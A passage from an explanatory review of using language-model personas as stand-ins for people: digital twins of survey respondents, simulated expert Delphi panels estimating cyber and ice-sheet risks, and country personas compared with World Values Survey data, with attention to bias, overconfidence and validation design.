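The Columbia outcomes were much less closely related to the background data the twins were given. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same data plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below 0.29. So 500 answers about personality and reasoning are apparently weak predictors of whether someone will trust a hiring algorithm, which limits how much a better language model could help. The twins matched the correlation the statistical model reached after training on roughly 180 participants, which makes them useful when nobody has been asked the question yet.

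The two studies are therefore compatible. A twin can often infer attitudes close to those the person has already described, but it struggles with new kinds of questions. The hospital's patients may have told their doctors a lot about their heart health without revealing whether they would hesitate to call an ambulance.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five patterns in the twins' mistakes. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no persona (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's answers (0.252). This comparison is slightly biased against the twins, because human answers contain noise that no model could predict, while answers from the same model share its tendencies.

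Stereotyping is a related problem. The full twins were even closer to twins that had only demographic facts, with an average gap of 0.132. Although the full twins had hundreds of answers to draw on, they mostly responded as a typical person of that age, sex and party would.

The third distortion is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The most likely explanation is that these people wrote more of the training text, though Peng and colleagues did not test this.

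The several tendencies grouped under ideological bias do not form an obvious ideology. The twins' answers showed more belief that people are fair, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and less objection to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins also gave ideas lower creativity ratings because a human had produced them.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, and they made fewer reasoning errors. This could seriously mislead the hospital committee. The leaflet exists because some real patients don't know that returning chest pain needs an ambulance, and simulated patients won't reproduce that gap in knowledge.

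One exception was the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is preselected. The simulated twins showed it strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the published result from their training text. Validating a simulation on classic experiments can therefore make it look more human than it is.

Park and colleagues later checked for these distortions in their own data. Their demographic twins agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but with the real person only 61% of the time. Twins based on interviews and survey answers agreed with that simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. The accuracy gap between education groups also shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and the ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.70 to 0.87.

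The simulated opinions still followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 among the demographic twins and 0.38 among the combined twins. The twins also remained just as hyper-rational in the economic games. No version of them predicted the participants' choices better than the average choice did, which suggests that people's self-descriptions are a poor guide to how they use money.

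Three members of the team, including Park, have co-founded a company that develops simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but the reanalysis came afterwards.

### Responses to a change

The five psychology experiments in the interview study tested the last of the levels. In one, some participants read that a nursing home employee had switched patients' medications on purpose, and others read that the switch was an accident. The researchers then compared how many in each group assigned blame. The size of such an effect is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

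Across the five experiments, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones (0.92 for the combined twins), though five experiments are very few for a correlation. The combined twins overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographic twins by 8.2. In one experiment, the demographic twins produced a significant effect, but the participants showed no detectable effect.

A researcher who planned a trial from an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. The committee could cautiously use a simulation to choose between two leaflets, but not to predict how many more patients would call an ambulance.

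### Relevant information and large amounts of it

Three digital twin studies from 2026 support the idea that relevance matters more than volume. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from the same public dataset as the Columbia team, using several newer models. The twins were 68% to 72% accurate on 17 reasoning and judgement tasks. Correlations within a person's profile of answers were medium to large, but correlations across people on single questions were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half the tasks, no better than chance.

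The twins in this study were also too rational. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but at most 9.4% of twins did on the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure. When one model's twins were shown a high or low number meant to sway their estimate of how many African countries there are, they gave the correct answer of 54 almost every time.

For personality questions, using only the most relevant background answers worked nearly as well as using the full set. Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins afterwards with a sample of real answers. Adjusting each question's average largely removed the errors in the group means but hardly changed the correlations across people, as one would expect if matching the group and matching the differences between individuals are separate.

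In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made twins of 500 participants in a German household survey, which asks over 900 questions a year about subjects such as work, family and spending. They tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the Columbia figure. The most likely reason for the higher correlation is that the held-back questions came from the same survey as those used to build the twins. A company that wants to fill gaps in its own customer data is in a similar position, so the result is encouraging for that purpose.

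Twins given the person's raw past questions and answers were more accurate than twins given a written portrait, at least when all the data were available. More data helped, but the gains levelled off once the twins had the most informative three-quarters of it. Letting the model reason before answering improved the ordering of people but did not change accuracy.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models only a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate than those they gave without any text, or than guesses based on the general population. Adding more posts did not steadily improve accuracy. The models were least accurate for people with very high or very low scores, because their answers often stayed near the middle of the scale.

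As a check, Di Cursi and colleagues also replaced the posts with the person's actual personality scores. GPT-4 turned these into fairly consistent questionnaire answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So the model could play an anxious introvert when given the scores, but it could not infer those traits from the Facebook posts. All four models in the study are old, and a current one might infer more.

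### Life stories on base models

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that researchers have been testing the wrong kind of model. A base model can continue text in the voices of a great many people, and post-training narrows it to one, the helpful assistant. An assistant told to role-play a patient has to reverse that narrowing, so on this view many reported failures of language models are specific to assistants.

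The argument has a simple mathematical form. If z stands for the possible authors of a text, a base model's probability for an answer is roughly

P(answer | context) = sum over z of P(answer | context, z) × P(z | context).

The model mixes the answers that different authors would give, weighted by how likely each author is to have written the context. A long personal story narrows the range of likely authors through tone and detail as well as stated facts. Kang calls such a story a backstory and uses it in four steps:

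1. A base model receives an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" and writes many first-person life stories.
2. The model answers demographic questions as each narrator, which gives a probability for each age group, income level and so on.
3. A program matches the stories to a real sample. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the real person's traits.
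4. The model reads the matched story, followed by the survey question, and answers.

These simulated respondents matched the real distribution of answers to Pew Research Center surveys more closely than earlier persona methods did, including for under-represented groups, and they answered related questions more consistently. With longer, interview-style stories, they reproduced the way Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, and in money-sharing games they favoured their own party as real partisans do. Kang also compared base models with assistants from seven model families on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned higher probability to what the human speakers wrote, and their own text was more varied.

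This is good evidence about averages and spread. It does not address the Columbia result on individuals, because a backstory describes an invented person who shares a few traits with a real one. Kang's matching could fill a survey with plausible patients and still not identify which of the hospital's own patients would hesitate to call an ambulance.

The criticism of role-play also applies more to some twin studies than to others. Park and colleagues told the model to answer as the person, but then asked it to "predict how this person answered", which is closer to a third-person forecast than to role-play.

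### Post-training and human likeness

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of Kang's premise in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is a real English word.

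The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the key each person pressed. The score for one response is −log P(response), so the penalty is large when the model gave almost no probability to what the person did. This rewards a model for accurately predicting how often people make mistakes, which a count of correct guesses would not.

In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the assistant made from it. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These gaps are small but have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving. The gap was largest for reasoning and language tasks, where participants often gave wrong answers and assistants are trained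 to give correct ones.

Post-training seems to have changed which answer the model favours as well as how confident it is. The assistants' top choice matched people's answers less often than the base model's did. If the assistants were only overconfident, putting nearly all the probability on one answer when people vary, their top choice should have matched just as often.

Binz and colleagues also tested personas by adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and any diagnosis, in the form of a short interview. This made almost no difference to predictions of individual responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The result held for both base models and assistants, so using a base model is not enough to make a short persona informative. It also held for experiments on development, where age is known to matter. However, the facts were much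 less detailed than a life story or a two-hour interview, and a participant's education may have little to do with which key they press next.

Further training can also make a model more human-like if the training data records human behaviour. Centaur, a Llama model trained on an earlier part of the same collection, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on new tasks. It did worse than GPT-4.1 when the Columbia team used it to run their twins, possibly because its base model is older or the format was unfamiliar.

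Park and colleagues had more success with training closer to the task. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than the leading ones, on other participants' interviews and answers. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. With the same training but only demographic facts, the model reached 62.2%.

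## Professional personas compared with working professionals

The hospital committee's simulated cardiologist represents a profession, so the natural check is to ask real cardiologists the same questions. Few researchers have made this comparison, because specialists are busy and expensive. Most of the detailed comparisons come from computer security, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. In one project, a panel of personas matched a group of human experts more closely than a second human group did. In another, simulated security staff had almost nothing in common with the real staff they represented.

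### The Delphi method

Some of the questions people most want to ask experts have no known answers to check against. For example, nobody can look up the probability that a criminal group with a certain AI model would break into a certain kind of company. Even a real break-in would be weak evidence about the probability, since one could happen whether it was 10% or 90%.

Organisations that need such a number often use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments without names, which makes it harder for one person to dominate. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five American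 nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz give every role in this procedure to a language model. For questions about cyber risk, it works as follows:

1. An analyst writes down the quantity to estimate and gathers the evidence.
2. The model receives both under five different personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
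3. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
4. The model, now acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments without attributing them to anyone.
5. Each persona reads the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
6. A program combines the final estimates, using the mean for most single numbers and the median where a few very large values would distort it.

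The estimate of persona j in round r is

q_j(r) = M(Q, E, π_j, F(r − 1)),

where M is the model, Q the question, E the evidence, π_j the persona and F(r − 1) the feedback from the previous round. There is no feedback before the first round, so at that stage only the persona and chance separate one panellist from another. From the second round on, every estimate also depends on the others through F.

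The savings are large. Repeating one human study, on ransomware, with GPT-5.1 took about eleven minutes and cost $11.

### Checking estimates without an answer key

Lorenz and Fritz argue that a reliable estimator must pass at least two tests. It must be accurate on similar quantities that somebody can check, and its estimates must improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong too.

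For the quantities that could be checked, the researchers used the published scores of AI agents on three collections of hacking tasks. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, BountyBench has real software flaws that agents must detect, exploit or patch, and CyberGym has 1,507 flaws in open-source software. The researchers hid one score at a time, showed the panel the remaining scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. The table gives the correlation between estimated and real scores, with the average error in percentage points in brackets.

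| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 (5.7) | 0.95 (6.1) | (12.3) |
| Cybench | 0.97 (4.5) | 0.98 (4.9) | (20.0) |
| CyberGym | 0.91 (5.6) | 0.93 (4.9) | (16.7) |

These results are good, although the BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' skill. The agents patched between 25% and 90% of the flaws but detected at most 12.5%, so a panel gets a high correlation just by knowing that detection is harder. Within each type of task, the correlation was 0.71. The personas were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

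To test the effect of evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only the numbers. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative values make sense because a panel that sees only numbers guesses near the average of the visible scores, and that average is lower when the hidden score is high. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement. One persona then reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet but clearly stronger than o3-mini, and chose a score in between. When asked to recall the Cybench results outright, the models were off by an average of 18.9 and 13.4 points, so they had not simply memorised the scores.

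The tests show that these models can fill a gap in a table when they know something about the neighbouring entries. Estimates about criminals are harder because there may be no neighbouring entries. The tests also used only the first round, with no feedback, and had no panel without personas for comparison. The high correlations are therefore evidence about the models' knowledge and do not show that personas or the Delphi procedure improve it.

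### Two human groups and two simulated ones

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to successfully develop and deploy malware with a language model's help. The experts started from a probability of 25% without such help. They then considered five Cybench puzzles in turn, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest puzzle and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

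The experts worked in two groups, whose reasoning diverged. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are tidy and real malware development is messy, so the same model would help only a little. The groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points.

When Lorenz and Fritz gave their personas the same task, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 points and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. Both simulated panels were closer to Group A than Group B was. Estimates in all four panels rose from around 30% for the easiest puzzle to between 38% and 82% for the hardest.

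But the result looks less impressive when compared with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right. A panel within 5.0 points of Group A must be at least 11.6 points from Group B on average, and the Opus panel, which mostly gave higher estimates than Group A, was even further away.

The human groups were also small. Only seven experts took part to the end, and by the fourth puzzle the published answers come from three people in Group A and two in Group B. Discussing that puzzle moved the groups further apart. Group A's average rose from 52% to 58%, mainly because one member moved from 40% to 55%, while Group B's fell from 34% to 33%. The 16.6-point gap therefore partly reflects which experts happened to be grouped together, and it is an easy standard to beat.

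The personas' estimates differed most from the humans' on a puzzle called Unbreakable, at 51% to 61% compared with 30% to 39% for the human groups. The fastest team had taken about two hours to solve it, but some experts suspected that it was tedious rather than difficult. The personas may have been more inclined than the humans to treat the solving time as a sign of difficulty.

### Probabilities, counts and ice sheets

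In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts to estimate ten quantities in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Lorenz and Fritz repeated this study too. The comparison is not fully independent, since Fritz is an author of both papers and the personas were adapted from ones in the earlier paper.

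The simulated panels followed the human medians well on probabilities but less well on counts. The table shows the final medians for two counts, assuming the most capable AI in the study.

| Quantity | Without AI | Nine experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making such attacks | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Unlike a probability, an estimate of the number of criminals has no upper limit. Both models gave similar reasons for restraint, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, so a reader could not tell from the explanations alone that one model expected over six times as many criminal groups as the other.

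The direction of the error also varies. Simulated experts in the original ransomware study mostly gave lower counts than the humans and expressed less uncertainty, while Opus gave much higher counts here. So a user can't correct for the error by always adjusting the counts in the same direction.

Long-range forecasts matched even less well. Computer models are seriously limited in predicting how fast ice sheets will melt, as *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* explains, so climate scientists also rely on expert judgement. In 2019, Bamber and colleagues published 22 specialists' estimates of how much ice from Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea levels up to the year 2300. Lorenz and Fritz wrote new personas for this subject, including a glacier specialist and an expert on past climates.

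They report that the simulated panels track the human medians in the near term and diverge later. This overstates the near-term agreement, since in the high-warming scenario the personas expected about 65 mm by 2050 and the humans expected 120 mm. By 2300, the GPT-5.1 median was still about half the human median, while the Opus median nearly matched the human one, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The human study appeared before both models' training data ended, so the models may have seen its results.

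The ice-sheet study also shows a limit of testing whether estimates respond to evidence. Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 a few years of newer measurements that barely departed from the earlier trend. Its median estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. A reduction is plausible, but it is hard to know whether so little data justifies a 20% reduction, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about its size.

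### A ransom of $550,000 or $165,000

The briefing in the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. It then asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. A literal reader would count the 70% who pay nothing and calculate 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. The researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, because another part of their risk model already covered the payment rate. The human panel answered the question as the researchers intended.

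Four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000 and estimated between $170,000 and $180,000 for the least capable AI. The researchers had intended the figure without AI to be $550,000. The personas' calculation was reasonable given the badly worded question, but comparing their estimates with the intended figure would have suggested that AI makes ransomware less profitable.

The network defender was the exception on both models, starting from $550,000. The mediator then told the Opus panel that its estimates averaged $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher. The Opus defender cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The GPT-5.1 defender kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

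In the Opus panel, feedback removed the only answer that fitted the researchers' intention, although feedback is meant to spread good arguments. The mediator's summary conveyed that somebody disagreed but apparently not why. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the reasoning the models produced before answering, because the Opus personas' written explanations did not mention the calculation. When they reworded the question to ask explicitly for the amount paid by victims who pay, all ten personas gave first answers within 6% of $550,000.

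The human answers made the problem obvious, but most users of a simulated panel won't have human answers to compare. They can still check the first round for disagreements that the final average hides. Here, one estimate of $575,000 next to four of about $175,000 strongly suggests that the estimates rest on different readings of the question.

### How much the persona contributes

Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the estimates in the ransomware study depended on the persona and how much on the model. The table gives the average difference per task in percentage points.

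| Comparison | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Switching from the malware analyst to the compliance officer changed an estimate about half as much as switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus. After feedback, the difference between personas nearly vanished. The difference between models had less chance to shrink, because each panel used only one model and received feedback only from its own panellists. If panels had mixed the two models, their estimates might have moved closer together, which could have made them more or less accurate.

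Even the 2.4 points may overstate the effect of the personas, because two answers from the same persona would also differ somewhat by chance. Lorenz and Fritz don't report how much. As the formulas for panels suggested, giving one model five job titles is a poor substitute for asking five independent experts.

For the malware questions, they also replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", whose prompt emphasised careful reasoning about probabilities instead of security experience. The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Opus, and the direction of the change depended on the model. Both changes are small compared with the 16.6-point difference between the human groups. The experiment shows that the specialist descriptions mattered little, but because a superforecaster is still a persona, it doesn't show how a panel with no personas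 would have done.

The personas did affect the written reasons. GPT-5.1 referred to its role or background in 19% of its explanations and Opus in 10%, while the human experts never did. The simulated panels cited the panel's average in roughly half of their explanations. The humans almost never cited it, although they also moved towards it. The humans still disagreed more than the simulated panels after feedback. The paper's measure of spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the humans, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1. A simulated panel's narrow final range is a misleading sign of certainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round spread and disagreement between models instead.

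### Simulated staff in a security centre

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They surveyed two managers, two analysts and two specialists about the use of AI in their security operations centres, the departments that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The six worked in fields such as healthcare, finance and energy.

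The researchers then had six language models answer as the same six people, based on details such as their role, industry and organisation size. Each model did this ten times. The models' answers had little in common with those of the real staff, and in most cases the similarity score was zero. The simulated staff tended to give moderate answers in line with general good practice, whereas the real staff often disagreed with one another.

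Six respondents is a very small sample, and their disagreement makes the result harder to interpret. If two managers give opposite answers because their centres work differently, there is no typical manager for a model to imitate. The models were also old or small, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the best and a Llama model of only 3 billion parameters among the weakest. The published system prompt tells the model to imagine being a "population" of experts and to number the answers by expert. The model apparently generated all six simulated experts in one conversation, which may have made them more alike or led it to invent contrasts.

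Two further comparisons make sample size a less likely explanation for the study's results. When the models simulated the answers of 20 practitioners from an earlier study of security alarms, they got the general shape of the distribution roughly right but gave too much weight to answers that few practitioners had chosen. When they simulated a yearly industry survey covering most years from 2017 to 2025, they did poorly throughout and missed the changes from year to year. They did no better on surveys published before their training ended than on later ones.

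Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated staff are useful for trying out a questionnaire and suggesting hypotheses but cannot replace real respondents. That seems right for this kind of survey, though much of the failure comes from the questions, which ask how many alerts a centre receives each day, what share are false, which tasks it has automated and whether it runs around the clock. A description such as "manager at a healthcare company" does not contain the answers, and a real manager from another healthcare company would probably get many of them wrong too.

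### An AI panellist with no persona

In a third project, *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with panels of senior health and fitness professionals and reported 95% agreement. They gave Gemini rules for summarising a fixed set of public sources, including instructions to note conflicts and not to extrapolate. They did not ask it to play a doctor or a coach, so the study provides no evidence for or against adding a persona.

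The paper reports the 95% figure inconsistently. In one phase, Gemini rated statements from six published expert agreements on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, using only sources from before each agreement. The results section reports full alignment on 38 of 40 statements (95%), but the discussion reports 84% of 32. The appendix lists 53 statements, of which 46 (87%) count as aligned.

More importantly, the experts had agreed with 52 of those 53 statements. A program that always answered "agree" would have matched the direction of their opinion on 98% of them. When experts share a view on a statement, they usually endorse it, so such statements make a very easy test.

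In another phase, six sleep specialists and Gemini rated the 20 insomnia statements afresh, and Gemini's ratings agreed in direction with the majority's on 19. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping pills, which Gemini endorsed based on short-term results, while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data and limits on prescribing. The specialists also justified their ratings with experience, practical constraints and the timing of treatment, none of which appeared in Gemini's reasons.

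The project also raises the question of which professionals a model should be compared with. Gemini's view differed from that of six senior experts on only four of 159 topics in strength and fitness training. Less experienced practitioners gave ratings in the same direction as the senior experts only 65% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and Gemini had helped to write the questionnaire, which may have favoured it. Still, a model trained on published guidance may resemble the people who write guidance more than those who carry it out. A family doctor simulated for the hospital committee might therefore sound more like a member of a national guideline committee than a working family doctor.

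### Public evidence and private experience

The ransomware panel and the security staff answered very different kinds of questions. The ransomware experts received a description of the attack, a set of starting figures and a puzzle that indicated what the AI could do. The personas received the same material and had only to combine it with general knowledge of the field, much of which is in print. Answers to the staff survey depended mainly on information from the respondents' own workplaces.

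The starting figures also bring estimates closer together. On the easiest malware puzzle, all four panels answered between 27% and 34%, close to the 25% they had just read. Their answers varied more when they had to imagine more capable AI. Part of the agreement between personas and experts therefore probably comes from sharing a starting figure, so it gives little assurance that they would agree on questions without one.

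Estimates and opinions also differ in whether people who disagree can all be right. When nine experts give different estimates of the same probability, most of them must be wrong, but six managers who name different obstacles to using AI may each be right about their own centre. A model that answers with the most common obstacle leaves out the differences between centres that the survey was meant to find.

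The projects also differed in other ways. Lorenz and Fritz used newer models and compared the averages of panels, which is easier than matching individuals. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Better models should narrow the gap mainly on questions that public knowledge can answer, because they would still lack private facts such as how many alerts a particular company received last Tuesday.

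The hospital committee could reasonably give a simulated panel three published trials and ask what share of patients on two anti-clotting drugs will have a serious bleed within a year, but the committee should ask a real nurse how often the ward's phone goes unanswered at night.

### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers already use simulated panels without comparing them with working professionals. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) rated training networks on which security staff practise. They had ChatGPT 5 simulate a panel of four professions and decide how much each of ten criteria should count. The panel gave 32% of the weight to realism and under 2% to cost. With these weights, a simulated power grid scored higher than a simulated vehicle network. If all ten criteria count equally, the vehicle network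 scores higher, averaging 2.9 out of 5 against the power grid's 2.4.

The panel's judgements passed a standard consistency check, which shows only that they did not contradict one another very much. Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative and acknowledge that no real experts have confirmed them. This example shows that weights from a simulated panel can decide the outcome of an evaluation, even though they look like a technical detail.

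A convincing validation would need many more professionals than any of these studies had. On the fourth malware puzzle, the five remaining experts gave final estimates of 55%, 60%, 60%, 33% and 33%. The mean is 48% and the standard deviation is 14 points, so the standard error of the mean is about 6 points (14/√5), which is larger than the 5.0-point gap that made GPT-5.1 look close to Group A. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 49 experts (14²/2²), and more if they discuss the question first, because discussion makes their answers less independent.

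The professionals and the model should receive the same briefing and the same questions, whose answers the model cannot have seen in training. The professionals should also answer some questions twice to show how consistent their answers are. When a persona stands for one particular person, a real colleague should try to predict that person's answers from the same short description the model gets. If the colleague does no better than the model, the model's errors come from the description.

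To isolate the persona's effect, a study would also have to run the same model equally often with an unrelated profession, with no persona and with an equivalent plain instruction. It should test at least two models and include a simple program that always gives the starting figure or always agrees. Readers would have interpreted Speed and Metwally's 95% quite differently if they could have compared it with the score of such a program.

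Agreement with professionals is only a proxy for accuracy, and the answers to some questions can be checked within months. The hospital could give its cardiologists, the personas and the plain Assistant the same records and ask each to predict how many heart patients in each ward will return as emergencies in the next quarter. It would store the predictions and compare them with the actual numbers when the quarter ends.

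## Cultural personas compared with national surveys

The hospital could check its simulated cardiologist against patient records, but no record shows what opinions a simulated patient who moved from Ghana last year should express. The closest available check on a cultural persona is a national survey. Researchers have asked people in more than a hundred countries the same questions about religion, family, trust and politics, and anyone can ask a persona those questions and compare the answers.

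### What a country label stands for

No single Ghanaian can represent Ghana, so the label "a person from Ghana" can at best stand for the spread of answers among Ghanaian adults, or for a summary such as their average. The label may also describe a different population from the one surveyed, because surveys of Ghana interview people who live there, while "from Ghana" can include emigrants, who may be younger or richer than those who stay.

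Most studies of cultural personas use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and draws large, representative samples from 120 countries and territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of its questions into a two-dimensional map. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that one dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to their kin when they plan their lives. Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner and Jordan near the opposite one.

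The two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten questions. This figure is based on national averages, so it tells us little about how much people within a country differ. Some critics argue that one dimension would work as well as two, and others argue that the map makes poorer countries look backward.

### Country prompts on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten map questions. When the prompt described the model only as "an average human being", all five gave answers typical of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, and Ghana was among the three countries furthest away.

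The researchers then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country or territory, and did this for 107 places. GPT-4o's average distance from the real population fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units, but 1.57 is still roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

The country prompt moved GPT-4 and its two successors closer to 71–81% of the countries. GPT-3 also moved closer to 80% of them, so this share is a poor measure of progress between models. GPT-3 moved much less, however, with its average distance falling from 2.39 to 2.11.

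The prompt worked very well for Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, where GPT-4o's answers were already very close to the survey's without the prompt, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The results for Switzerland and Luxembourg were similar to Finland's. The distances don't show which way the answers moved, but the model may have exaggerated traits it associates with these countries.

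### Role-play and forecasting

Ten questions from a famous map are a narrow test. Wedgwood and colleagues used 101 questions from the survey and four newer models. They tested 13 combinations of country and interview language, such as Jordan in Arabic, India in Hindi and Kenya in English, with four framings. For Kenya, these were:

- **Language only.** The question in the local language, with no mention of a country.
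- **User's country.** "I am from Kenya."
- **Role-play.** "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- **Forecast.** "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

The model gives one answer, while the survey gives a distribution of answers, so the researchers needed a way to measure the distance between the two. For questions with ordered options, they used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

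Suppose that a question has four options and that 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose options 1 to 4.

| Model's answer | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1×0 + 0.2×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.4×3) ÷ 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.1×1 + 0.2×0 + 0.3×1 + 0.4×2) ÷ 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.1×2 + 0.2×1 + 0.3×0 + 0.4×1) ÷ 3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | (0.1×3 + 0.2×2 + 0.3×1 + 0.4×0) ÷ 3 | 0.33 |

No answer reaches zero, because people disagree and the model can choose only one option. Option 3 is the best choice, although people most often choose option 4.

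The main score, directional alignment, is the gap for the model's default answer in English minus the gap for its answer under the new framing. A model that moves from option 1 to option 3 scores 0.67 − 0.27 = 0.40. If it moves to option 4 instead, it changes its answer more but scores only 0.33. A negative score means the framing moved the model's answer away from those of the real population.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
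|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasts beat role-play for three models and tied with it for Claude. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini, forecasts did better in all 13 groups. The gains were modest. GPT-5.4's forecasts closed about a fifth of its original gap of 0.343, and its role-play closed about a tenth. Part of the gap can never close, as the example shows, so these fractions somewhat understate the improvement. Gemini declined to answer more often when forecasting, especially in Arabic, so its two scores cover slightly different questions.

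Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that telling a model to "answer as if" it were from a given country still prompts it for its own opinion, while asking for a forecast is plainly asking about somebody else. The wording may have contributed to this, since every English prompt ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view", an odd instruction for a model playing someone else.

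The advantage of forecasting may therefore depend on how minimal the role-play prompt is. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, by Abels and colleagues, compares more than a dozen longer role-play and prediction instructions, and the choice among them made only a modest difference. The best one told the model that it was taking part in a social science simulation and should answer as someone living in the country would, embracing the persona's values as its own.

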